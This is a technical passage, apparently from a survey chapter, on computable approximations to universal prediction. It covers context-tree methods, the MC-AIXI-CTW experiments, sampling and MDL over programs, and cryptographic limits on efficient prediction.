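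More computation would not fix this. The counter needs only a few steps per bit, while a depth-48 predictor already updates 49 nodes per bit. A context tree cannot express "add one to the previous number". It has to learn separately what follows each context, and a context long enough to contain the previous number hardly ever recurs. CTW probably fails on the binary digits of π in the same way, although nobody has proved that all blocks of the same length occur equally often.

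Willems and colleagues also mention a version with no maximum depth. It reaches the lowest possible loss per bit on every stationary ergodic source, roughly one whose statistics stay the same and show up in any sufficiently long sample. This guarantee does not help predict the counter, because the counter's statistics are those of a fair coin.

With a depth of 2, CTW learns the repeating sequence 0011, which the predictor with separate counts after 0 and after 1 could not learn. But CTW is computable, so there is also a diagonal sequence that it cannot learn.

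### Trees and statistics that change over time

A small tree often predicts better at first because it has few probabilities to learn, while a larger one predicts better later. CTW's guarantee compares it only with a single tree used throughout. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaces the fixed average at each node with one that allows the better choice between stopping and splitting to change over time. The mixture then covers sequences of trees, and the work per bit is still proportional to $D$. If one tree is best throughout, the regret bound rises by $(d+1)\log_2 n$, where $d$ is that tree's depth. For the three-leaf tree and a million bits, this adds about 60 bits to the earlier bound of 35.5.

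The comparison of the two methods used the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of files for testing compression, and contexts of 48 bits (six bytes). Switching produced smaller files in 14 of 18 cases, by up to 7%, and the other four were less than 2% larger. Practical adjustments made a larger difference on some files. One adjustment multiplied the old counts by 0.98 at every update to give recent data more weight. Together with contexts of 160 bits, the adjustments reduced one file from 1.95 to 1.31 bits per byte. The theorem covers only the version without these adjustments.

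The statistics of a sequence can also change over time while the tree stays the same. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) applies a similar recursion to time. It either treats a stretch of data as one segment or splits it in half and repeats the choice for each half. The method works with any underlying predictor and multiplies the computation by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

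Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 512 tosses and 10% of the time for the next 512. A single KT estimate sees roughly equal counts of heads and tails, and its total log loss is about 1,029 bits. A predictor that knew both probabilities and when the change happened would expect to lose 480 bits. The partition with one split adds 3 bits for its shape and at most 11 for its two unknown probabilities, so the mixture loses about 494 bits at most. A change away from the midpoint adds more, because the recursion needs several splits to isolate it.

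### The MC-AIXI-CTW experiments

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent modelled on AIXI that uses CTW in place of M and randomly samples possible futures instead of planning exhaustively. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, all encoded as bits. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward. The contexts include the agent's actions, but the trees don't predict them.

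The accuracy guarantee carries over if the environment's probabilities depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles and do not change over time. With deep enough contexts, the total expected squared error grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles.

The table lists eight of the nine tasks. The third column is the context depth divided by the number of bits in a cycle, which is how many cycles back the agent could look. The last column shows how much experience the agent needed to play nearly optimally.

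| Task | Context depth (bits) | Cycles in the context | Cycles of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 32 | about 11 | 5,000 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | about 9 | 2,500 |
| Tiger (choosing between two doors) | 96 | about 9 | 25,000 |
| Extended tiger | 96 | about 7 | 50,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 |
| Noughts and crosses | 64 | about 3 | 500,000 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | about 5 | 10,000 |
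| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 42 | about 5 | 5,000,000 |

Rock-paper-scissors suits a context tree well. The opponent plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random, so a short context contains everything that helps predict its next move. In noughts and crosses, the observation shows the whole board, so the agent hardly needs memory. But the board has up to 19,683 encodings, and the trees must learn many similar positions separately, which probably explains much of the half million cycles.

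The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent's 96-bit contexts covered fewer than four cycles. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. The erratic behaviour may have been due to the short memory or to the planner, which looked only four moves ahead.

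On the other eight tasks, the agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, although Active-LZ was too slow to run on noughts and crosses. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because Veness and colleagues had to write their own version and choose many of its details. Rewards also depend on planning, so they measure prediction only indirectly. A simpler planner with the same predictor did almost as well on most tasks, which suggests that accurate prediction accounted for much of the success. The clear exception was extended tiger, where the simpler planner's average reward was −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the original planner.

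Neural networks now lead in compression, the field CTW came from. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that the best program reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes, compared with 323 for the common program gzip. No known recursion averages exactly over all the settings of such a network. CTW is still used where the exact mixture matters. For instance, *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* uses it as a component of a statistical estimator.

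## Truncating, sampling and selecting among hypotheses

Arbitrary programs rarely share parts as context trees do, so a predictor with $2^{40}$ programs in its mixture usually must leave out most of them. It can drop those with little weight, draw a random sample, or forecast with only the best one. Each shortcut preserves a different part of the dominance argument.

### How much probability an approximation can lose

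Suppose that $\tilde\xi$ approximates the mixture ξ and keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its probability on every string:

$$\tilde\xi(x)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi(x).$$

Suppose also that $\tilde\xi$ is a semimeasure, so its values for $x0$ and $x1$ never add up to more than its value for $x$. The product of its forecasts along $x$ is then at least $\tilde\xi(x)$, and its total log loss is at most

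$$-\ln\tilde\xi(x)\le-\ln\xi(x)-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. An approximation that loses half the probability adds at most one bit of log loss (0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms) over the whole sequence, and one that loses 99.9% adds about ten bits. Filan and colleagues use the same tolerance when they require a source's probabilities to be correct only up to a constant factor.

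Estimates within a constant factor of $\xi$ can still predict badly if they don't form a semimeasure. Suppose an algorithm estimates $\xi(x0)$ and $\xi(x1)$ separately, and each estimate is either exact or half the true value. If the data are fair coin tosses and the estimate for the bit that occurs is always the halved one, rescaling gives that bit a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The predictor then loses an extra 0.41 nats at every step, even though every estimate is within a factor of two.

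The lemma doesn't help with computable approximations of M itself. Every computable semimeasure has a diagonal source on which its loss grows without limit while M's stays finite, so the fraction of M that it keeps on that source falls to zero.

### Dropping the true hypothesis

A hypothesis with a tiny share of the weight can later hold nearly all of it. For example, a mixture might contain a fair coin with a weight close to one and a program that prints only 1s with a weight of $2^{-20}$. If the data are all 1s, the program's share rises to about 0.1% after ten observations. A predictor that discards every hypothesis below 1% drops the program while keeping 99.9% of the mixture's probability at that point.

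After 100 bits, the full mixture has lost about 20 bits in total, while the truncated mixture has lost 100 and loses another with every new observation. The lemma doesn't cover this case because it requires the approximation to keep at least a fixed fraction of the full mixture's probability on every string, including longer ones.

Truncation preserves the guarantee relative to the hypotheses that remain, and the only danger is dropping one that would have turned out best. Rescaling can only raise the remaining weights, so the regret relative to a remaining hypothesis with prior weight $w$ is still at most $-\log_2 w$ bits.

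A safer rule compares each hypothesis's share with its own prior weight and drops the hypothesis only when the share falls below, say, a thousandth of that weight. The share of μ is its prior weight divided by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$, so the rule drops μ only if this ratio exceeds 1,000. If μ generates the data, the ratio starts at one or less and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the sequence is. In the example, the program's share had risen a thousandfold, so this rule keeps it.

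But the rule can't drop any programs before the data arrive, so a predictor that can't run all $2^{40}$ programs at the start has to choose which ones to run without any data to guide the choice.

### Drawing programs at random

One way to choose programs is to imitate the definition of M: fill the input tape with coin flips, run the machine, keep the programs that print the data, and predict the next bit by counting what those programs print next. *A computational approximation to the AIXI model* (Pankov, 2007) proposed an agent based on a Monte Carlo algorithm of this kind, which samples programs according to their algorithmic probability. Veness and colleagues describe sampling from the speed prior as closely related. Schmidhuber's GUESS procedure samples from that prior using a time limit, which any practical sampler also needs.

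The difficulty is the number of samples. A particular 30-bit program turns up with a probability of $2^{-30}$, so a sampler needs about 1.07 billion draws on average to hit it once. After that many draws, there is still a 37% chance of having missed it, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3.2 billion. Simply listing every program of up to 30 bits takes 2.1 billion runs, so random sampling is no cheaper than enumeration. For a 100-bit program such as the cellular automaton's, the average is about $1.3\times10^{30}$ draws. (If several programs make the same forecasts, their combined probability is what counts.)

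A fixed sample of $N$ programs is itself a mixture with equal weights, so its regret relative to any program in the sample is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. With a billion samples the bound is about 30 bits, roughly the same as M's bound for a 30-bit program. If the sample contains a good program, sampling therefore loses hardly any accuracy, and its main drawback is the computation it requires.

The sample of programs has to stay fixed, because a predictor that draws a new one for every forecast no longer uses a single semimeasure, and its errors can accumulate. If 100 sampled programs fit the data at each step and each predicts a definite next bit, chance variation adds roughly 0.005 nats of loss per forecast while the outcome stays uncertain. Over a million such forecasts, the added loss is about 5,000 nats.

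### Importance sampling and learned proposals

Programs that fit the data may be rare under the prior but common under some other distribution. *Importance sampling* draws programs from this other distribution, the *proposal* $q$, and multiplies the weight of each program $p$ by its prior probability divided by $q(p)$. This makes the average agree with the original mixture.

If the proposal gives our 30-bit program a probability of 1/1,000, about 1,000 draws are enough to find it. Each draw of the program has a weight of $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million, which corrects for the proposal drawing it more often than the prior would. A proposal can also be worse than the prior. If it gives the right program a probability of $2^{-60}$, the sampler will almost certainly never draw it, and the estimates will not show that it is missing. Drawing half the samples from the prior ensures that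 finding a program takes at most about twice as many samples as it would with the prior alone. OOPS similarly limits the slowdown by reserving time for fresh programs.

A predictor can learn its proposal from earlier problems or from a large collection of human-written programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model trained on code to recover a hidden function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Prompted with the examples so far, the model writes candidate programs in a general-purpose language. The system runs each candidate with a time limit, weights it, and groups candidates that give the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. It then requests the correct output for the input expected to be most informative, and stops when one group has more than half the weight.

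On CodeARC, a benchmark for this task, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent using the language model alone, and it needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Control experiments indicated that the gains came from the choice of questions and the importance weights. This is good evidence that the weighting helps, although recovering a function is a different task from forecasting a long sequence.

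Their theory also shows that a program can take little data to identify but a lot of computation to find. If every answer is guaranteed to supply at least one bit of information, and no rival group has more prior weight than the right one, 30 answers are enough to identify a program with a prior probability of $2^{-30}$, which a sampler drawing from the prior would need about a billion attempts to find. A good proposal reduces the number of attempts but doesn't change the number of answers needed.

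In this system the language model also supplies the prior, so it plays the role of the reference machine. Importance weights correct for differences between the proposal and the prior, but not for a prior that favours the wrong programs. Chan and Cotterell found that the language model's poorly calibrated prior limited the method's accuracy.

### Particle filters and Markov chains

A *particle filter* updates a sample of programs as the data arrive. It runs, say, 1,000 programs side by side and multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave to the latest bit. Occasionally it replaces the set by drawing 1,000 programs from it in proportion to their weights, which duplicates programs with high weight and removes those with low weight. Every program continues from its current state, and the work per bit is about 1,000 times that of a typical program.

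Resampling is a random form of truncation and carries the same risk. In a filter that runs 1,000 programs, a program with 0.1% of the weight has about a 37% chance of disappearing at each resampling. Copies of a deterministic program all print the same bits, so they add nothing new, and the filter can end up running one program 1,000 times. Altering some of the copies can add variety, but the filter must run each altered program through the entire history to weight it properly.

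*Markov chain Monte Carlo* instead moves from one program to another by random changes. The Metropolis–Hastings version scores each program by its prior weight times the probability it gives the data. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the sampler always accepts a program with a higher score, and accepts one with a lower score with probability equal to the new score divided by the current one. For example, it accepts a program that fits equally well but is three bits longer one time in eight. If changes can lead from any program to any other, the chain in the long run visits each program in proportion to its weight in the updated mixture. The sampler doesn't need to compute the sum over all hypotheses, because it cancels out of the ratio.

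*Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this method to strategies made of four short programs. At each step, the sampler proposes changes to at least one program. It selects each of the two programs that set starting values with probability 1/10 and each of the other two with probability 1/5, so a useful program can stay in place while others change. Each strategy's score depends on how well it performs, so a slight improvement raises the score slightly and the chain can improve in small steps.

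Exact sequence data often provide no such steps. A deterministic program that prints 999 of 1,000 bits correctly assigns the data zero probability, the same as a program that prints nonsense. Unless a series of working programs leads to the right one, the chain may find it no faster than random draws would. Programs that output probabilities do better because their scores reflect partial success.

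Those probabilities may be hard to compute. In *Inducing Probabilistic Programs by Bayesian Program Merging* (2011), the prior penalises a program for each symbol it contains, and a randomised procedure estimates the data's probability under the program. Two searches on the same data can therefore end with different programs. The chain also has to run every proposed program on the full history. For the automaton, a million recorded bits would take $10^{15}$ cell updates per proposal.

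### Predicting with one best hypothesis

A predictor that can afford to run only one program has to select it. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle selects the hypothesis ν with the smallest value of

$$-\log_2 w_\nu-\log_2\nu(x),$$

where the first term is the length in bits of a description of the hypothesis and the second is the length of the data when the hypothesis is used to encode them. This is the hypothesis with the largest weight in the mixture after the data $x$. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive MDL as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method, and they treat maximum likelihood and several other principles of inference in the same way.

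The best hypothesis does not always give the best forecast. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, where the lower value is twice as probable given the evidence. MDL selects the lower value and forecasts heads with a probability of 1/3. The mixture gives 4/9 because it allows for the chance that the more probable hypothesis is wrong.

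Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, measured how much this difference can add up to. They considered two ways to predict. The *static* method finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. The *dynamic* method finds the best hypothesis for the data followed by 0 and the best for the data followed by 1, and compares their scores. Static prediction needs only one search and is much more common. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with it is, in the abstract, an approximation to static prediction.

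If the problem is realizable and the true source has prior weight $w$, the total expected squared error has these bounds:

| Predictor | Bound | For $w=2^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | $1/w+\ln(1/w)$ | about 1.05 million |
| Static MDL | $21/w$ | about 22 million |

All three bounds are finite, so even MDL's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But the mixture's bound grows linearly with the length of the source's description, while MDL's grows exponentially. For a 100-bit source, the mixture's bound is 69 and static MDL's is about $2.7\times10^{31}$. Vitányi and Li conclude, more favourably, that prediction by the shortest description is almost always optimal. The two results are compatible if theirs concerns the limit of the forecasts, since forecasts can converge to the right values after a very large total error.

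In the dynamic method, a string's score is the largest single term of the mixture. This is at least $w\,\mu(x)$, so dominance holds and contributes the usual $\ln(1/w)$ term. But the scores do not form a semimeasure, because the best hypotheses for $x0$ and $x1$ may differ, and their scores may add up to more than the score of $x$. Rescaling the scores adds to the error bound at each step, and these additions account for the extra $1/w$ term.

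### Sources on which the gap is real

The bounds are large partly because the errors really can be large. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true source prints 1s forever. It has $N-1$ rivals, one for each step up to $N-1$, and each rival prints 1s before its step and 0s from then on. All $N$ hypotheses have weight $1/N$.

At each of the first $N-1$ steps, one rival predicts a 0 and the true source predicts a 1, with equal scores, so dynamic MDL gives 0 and 1 equal probability. With $N=2^{20}$, its total squared error is about 524,000. The mixture weights each bit by the number of surviving hypotheses that predict it, so at first it gives 0 a probability of about one in a million. Its total squared error on the same sequence is about 1.3.

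Static MDL can do even worse. If hypotheses with earlier switching points have slightly more weight, it always selects the rival that is about to switch and gives the wrong bit a probability of one at each of those 1,048,575 steps. A search that keeps only the first program to fit the data has the same weakness. The gap is large for sources like this one, which have many rivals of similar weight that agree with them for a while and fail one at a time.

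The total error can also be large for coin tosses, but it does far less practical harm. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, studied a fair coin with alternative hypotheses that give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each halving the distance to 1/2. With $2^{20}$ hypotheses of equal weight, the sum of static MDL's expected squared errors on the probability of heads is at least about 12,500. An alternative that is wrong by δ stays plausible for roughly $1/\delta^2$ tosses and adds about $\delta^2$ to the sum each time, so every alternative adds a similar amount overall.

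The rival hypotheses close to 1/2 take an astronomical number of tosses to contribute their share of the total squared error. After a million tosses, Poland and Hutter's bound on the expected squared error of a single forecast is about 0.00011, or an error of roughly one percentage point. Anyone who stops after a feasible number of tosses will see only a small part of the total error.

### When selection does nearly as well

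For coins, even the total error is small if the hypotheses are spread out. Poland and Hutter showed that when parameters very close to the true one always have long descriptions, static MDL's total squared error is at most proportional to the length of the true parameter's description, as it is for the mixture. Binary fractions such as 0.101 satisfy this condition if each takes at least as many bits to describe as it has digits. The constant in the proof is large, but in simulations the total was at most half the description length in bits. The total is also small for a short list of candidate coins, because it grows at most in proportion to the number of candidates plus the description length of the true one.

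For any kind of source, if one hypothesis has a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, its forecast differs from the mixture's by at most $\varepsilon$, so selection is accurate at that step when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the switching example, the largest share is about one in a million at the start, a clear sign that selection may be inaccurate. A predictor can't calculate the largest share exactly when the mixture is too large to sum, but finding several hypotheses with weights similar to the selected one's is enough to show that selection is risky.

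Small squared error does not ensure small log loss. Poland and Hutter give the example of a fair coin and two equally weighted hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it always gives 0. If the first toss gives 0, static MDL selects the second hypothesis and assigns probability zero to a 1, which has a 50% chance of coming next. Its expected log loss is therefore infinite, while the mixture's log loss never exceeds that of the fair-coin hypothesis by more than one bit.

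Averaging over even a few good hypotheses avoids some of these failures. Veness and colleagues note that their agent's mixture has a stronger convergence guarantee than an earlier learner that predicts with the most probable context tree. But a predictor that can run its source only once per bit has no compute left for a second hypothesis, so it must select one.

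## Efficient prediction of efficiently generated data, and its link to cryptography

The diagonal argument does not settle whether a single predictor could learn every source that runs within a known polynomial time limit if the predictor can use only, say, the square of the sources' running time. The best evidence that no such predictor exists comes from cryptography.

### A fast source that no efficient predictor can learn

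A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast deterministic program that turns a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer string. It is secure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from truly random strings with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose a generator with 500 bits of code prints a million bits from a random 128-bit seed. The code and seed together form a 628-bit program, so M makes at most about 628 wrong guesses. (The speed prior $S_{Kt}$ would make at most a few dozen more.) An efficient predictor will make about 500,000 wrong guesses.

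A successful predictor would break the generator. Suppose it guessed 51% of the generator's bits correctly, or 510,000 out of a million. On a million truly random bits, it would average 500,000 correct guesses with a standard deviation of 500, so 510,000 is 20 standard deviations too high. Anyone could therefore tell the generator's output from random bits by running the predictor and counting its correct guesses.

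Trying every seed is not feasible either, because there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ of them.

The generator is a worse case than a diagonal source because it defeats every efficient predictor at once, for nearly all seeds, while a diagonal source is built to defeat only one. The generator can also be much faster than the predictors it defeats. Goldberg and colleagues explain that a cryptographic generator has to withstand attackers that run substantially longer than one evaluation of the generator.

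Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. A proof that either exists would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The negative results in this section therefore all rest on an unproven assumption, though most cryptographers accept it.

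Natural data may still be predictable even if the assumption is true. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the hardness results concern guarantees for all efficient sources, while practical machine learning exploits regularities in much narrower families. For example, no efficient predictor learns to predict an encrypted file, but one may learn to predict a weather record.

### The time-bounded universal distribution

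Solomonoff himself suggested in 1964 that one could limit the running time of the programs in his sum. The form now in use goes back to a 1990 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin. Fill the reference machine's input tape with $t$ random bits, run the machine for $t$ steps, and take whatever it has printed. The resulting distribution is the *time-bounded universal distribution*:

$$Q^t(x)=\Pr_{r\in\{0,1\}^t}\big[U^t(r)=x\big],$$

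where $U^t(r)$ is the output of the machine after $t$ steps on input $r$.

$Q^t$ has a dominance property like M's. If a source has a program of $s$ bits and runs within the time limit, $Q^t$ gives every string at least about $2^{-s}$ times the probability that the source gives it, though simulating the source may require a polynomially larger $t$. A predictor that used the conditional probabilities of $Q^t$ would therefore learn every source within the time limit about as well as M does. How hard its forecasts are to compute depends on exactly which quantity is needed from $Q^t$.

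**Sampling.** Drawing a string from $Q^t$ is easy. It takes $t$ coin flips and $t$ steps.

Computing the probability $Q^t(x)$ of a given string $x$ is hard if one-way functions exist. Every 10,000-bit output of the generator above has a probability of at least about $2^{-628}$, but at most about one in a million of all 10,000-bit strings can have a probability above $2^{-9{,}980}$, because the probabilities sum to at most one. Even a very rough estimate of $Q^t$ would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

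Prediction requires a sample from $Q^t$ that begins with the data so far. Suppose those data are the generator's first 5,000 bits. The program with the right seed has far more weight than a program that contains those bits verbatim, so the continuations would mostly agree with the generator's next bits. An efficient way to draw such continuations would again break the generator. Drawing ordinary samples until one starts with the right 5,000 bits could take about $2^{628}$ attempts.

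### Universal extrapolation

Conversely, if there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can continue prefixes. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested this in 1990 and called the method *universal extrapolation*, but they did not specify the algorithm. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) proves the claim and shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

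One can treat prediction as an inversion problem. The function to invert takes a random input $r$ and a length $k$, and returns the first $k$ bits that the reference machine prints on $r$ within $t$ steps. This function is easy to compute. Inverting it at the prefix $x$ means finding an input $r$ on which the machine's output begins with $x$. The rest of that output is a continuation of $x$.

The method needs an $r$ that is nearly uniformly random among all those that fit $x$, because an inverter free to return any of them might always return an unrepresentative one, such as a program that contains $x$ literally and then prints zeros. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if efficient algorithms can find some preimage for every easily computed function, they can also find nearly uniform ones. A uniformly random $r$ that fits $x$ is a draw from $Q^t$ conditioned on $x$, so the bits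 it outputs after $x$ have the right distribution.

The theorem in the 2023 paper covers sources with a hidden state. An efficient random process draws an initial state of $s$ bits. At each step, another efficient process prints a symbol and updates the state. If there are no one-way functions, a single polynomial-time algorithm learns all such sources. After a random number of symbols, up to a limit of order

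$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\delta},$$

its forecast is within ε of the true conditional distribution, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Conversely, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm achieves this. (Strictly, the equivalence concerns functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, because those are enough to make a predictor fail again and again.)

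Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum proved an earlier version in 2006, but their predictor needed the source's code and on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$ symbols. For a 128-bit state and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the new bound reduces the number of symbols from 128 million to 128,000, ignoring constant factors.

Hirahara and Nanashima also showed that several tasks that look easier are equivalent to this one. In one of them, a learner chooses inputs, sees the value of an unknown function on each, and then has to predict the function's value on a random input slightly better than by guessing. If an efficient algorithm can do this for typical efficient functions, then one-way functions don't exist, and universal extrapolation, a much stronger form of prediction, also works.

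Complexity theorists call a possible world Pessiland if it has no one-way functions but many NP problems are still hard on typical inputs. The name reflects that such a world would have neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. The 2023 paper proposes the name "Learnabilica" instead, because every efficient source there would be predictable in the sense of the theorem.

The difficulty of extrapolation is also equivalent to the difficulty of a compression problem. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ is a fixed polynomial in the length $n$ of $x$. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets the value wrong on at least a small share of the $n$-bit strings, such as $1/n^3$. The generator illustrates part of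 the connection. Its 10,000-bit outputs have programs of 628 bits, while most strings of that length have no program much shorter than 10,000 bits.

### Computational depth

An inverter that works on typical outputs may still fail on the data that a particular source produces. Suppose it fails on a set of strings with total probability $\eta$ under $Q^t$. The time required grows as some power of $1/\eta$, so it is useful to know how small $\eta$ has to be for a given string.

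The answer depends on the string's *computational depth*,

$$\mathrm{cd}^t(x)=-\log_2 Q^t(x)-K(x).$$

The first term is the string's description length when the programs must be fast, and the second is its description length when they have no time limit. A string is deep if its short descriptions are all slow. Hirahara and Nanashima interpret $2^{-\mathrm{cd}^t(x)}$ as roughly the probability that a random program finishes within $t$ steps, given that it prints $x$. At a depth of 10 bits, the programs that are fast enough make up about 1/1,000 of the total weight of the programs that print the string.

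An inverter with failure probability η can fail only on strings with a depth of at least about $\log_2(1/\eta)$. A slow program can work out which strings the inverter fails on. These strings have a total probability of only η, so a code reserved for them can describe each one in $\log_2(1/\eta)$ fewer bits than $-\log_2 Q^t(x)$, which makes $K(x)$ smaller by the same amount. For a prefix with a depth of 50 bits, an η slightly below $2^{-50}$ is therefore sufficient, but the running time is a power of $2^{50}$. In general, the time grows exponentially with depth.

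A source with a short, fast program rarely outputs deep strings. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that the probability of a depth above $k$ bits is at most about $t/2^k$. With $t=2^{30}$, or about a billion steps, the probability of a depth above 50 bits is at most about one in a million. The hidden states in the 2023 theorem are also rarely deep, since an efficient process draws them at random.

A source with a longer program can print deep strings if no efficient process chose the program's bits. An example is the alphabetically first 1,000-bit string whose probability under $Q^t$ is at most $2^{-1{,}000}$. Such a string must exist because the $2^{1{,}000}$ strings of that length have a total probability of at most one. A short program can find it by running the machine on every possible input, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is small, perhaps 200 bits. Its depth is then at least 800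 bits.

A source can store this string and print it with a program of a little over 1,000 bits that takes very little time to run. Suppose it then prints only zeros. Every later prefix begins with the deep string and is about as deep, so extrapolating from the whole prefix would take time exponential in 800 at every step. The naive method is therefore infeasible on this source, even though a person would soon predict the zeros.

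### Splitting the history into advice and context

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, avoid this drawback under an assumption stronger than the absence of one-way functions. They assume that there is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that, given any string $x$ of $n$ bits and any time limit $t$, outputs a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$ with high probability.

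The algorithm does not have to compute either complexity. When the two are far apart, it can return any value between them. The assumption would hold if P = NP, and also if all NP problems were merely easy on typical inputs. But it can't hold if secure generators exist. On a 10,000-bit output of our generator, the algorithm could return at most slightly above 628, while on most random strings it would have to return close to 10,000, so it would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

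The method cuts the history into blocks. The completed blocks are *advice*, an extra input that the random programs may read. The part of the current block that has already appeared is *context*, which the programs' output has to reproduce. Only the context requires inversion. For the source that stores a deep string, the string adds depth to the block in which it appears. Once that block is complete, the string is part of the advice, so a program can copy it, and the zeros that follow are shallow.

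Two facts make this work in general, and Hirahara and Nanashima derived both from their assumption. The first is that the output of a fast source with an $s$-bit program has, with high probability, a depth of at most order $s$. The second is a chain rule. If the sequence consists of $b$ blocks $x_1,\dots,x_b$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathrm{cd}^{t'}(x_i\mid x_{<i})\le \mathrm{cd}^{t}(x_1\dots x_b)+b\cdot O(\log t),$$

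where $t'$ is a polynomial in $t$ and the depth on the left is relative to the advice $x_{<i}$. The average depth of a block is therefore of order $s/b+\log t$. With enough blocks, the second term dominates, and time exponential in $\log t$ is only polynomial in $t$.

Putting the entire history into the advice would avoid inversion altogether, but it fails because the accuracy bound is useful only for long blocks. A similar chain rule for $-\log_2 Q^t$, together with dominance, limits the average extra log loss to about $s/b+\log_2 t$ bits per block. This is a small loss per symbol in a long block, but the limit is useless for a block of one symbol.

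As an example, set all hidden constants to one. Suppose the source has a 1,000-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps to print the whole sequence, and the forecasts should be within 0.1 of the true probability at 90% of positions. A block then has 30,000 bits, and 33 blocks make up a sequence of about a million bits. The extra log loss is at most about 30 + 30 = 60 bits per block, or 0.002 bits per symbol. At most 10% of positions can exceed ten times this average, and at the others Pinsker's inequality puts the forecast within about 0.08 of the true probability. If each block were a single bit, the bound would be about 30 bits of extra loss per symbol, which is worse than the maximum of one bit from always predicting 50%.

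The paper gives two versions of the predictor and a lower bound for any predictor. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the example again uses $s=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and one-bit symbols.

| | Length of sequence needed | In the example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version that receives the length in advance | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | 1 million | $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ |
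| Version that does not | $s\,n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ for $n$-bit symbols | 100 trillion | Polynomial in $t$ |
| Lower limit | $s/\varepsilon^2+s/\delta$ | 110,000 | Unlimited |

The first version needs about as much data as M does for the same accuracy, despite the time limit. Its running time is polynomial only for fixed δ. With $t=2^{30}$ and $\delta=0.1$, $t^{1/\delta}$ is $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$ steps. The second version has a better running time in theory but needs far more data. Goldberg and colleagues list it as an open problem to combine the first version's data requirement with a running time that is polynomial in all the parameters.

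Both versions need $s$ and $t$ as inputs. Their guarantee is weaker than M's, because one fixes an accuracy ε in advance and an error of up to ε may persist at every position.

### Predictors that need no unproven assumption

If one-way functions exist, as seems likely, the assumption behind this theorem is false. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore also asked which sources an efficient algorithm can predict in any case. Their answer uses *prequential* compression, which encodes each block with the help of the blocks before it. Let $q^t(y\mid z)$ be $-\log_2$ of the probability that a random program with access to $z$ prints $y$ within $t$ steps. Cut a sequence of $N$ bits into blocks $y_1,y_2,\dots$ of constant length. The sequence is prequentially compressible, up to ε, if

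$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j q^{t}(y_j\mid y_{<j})\le \varepsilon N+H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits that an ideal code for the whole sequence would need. The time limit $t$ is a fixed power of the length of $y_{<j}$.

They proved that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit to any constant accuracy if and only if the source satisfies this condition for every constant $\varepsilon>0$, with suitable block lengths and powers. The proof requires no assumptions about P versus NP or one-way functions.

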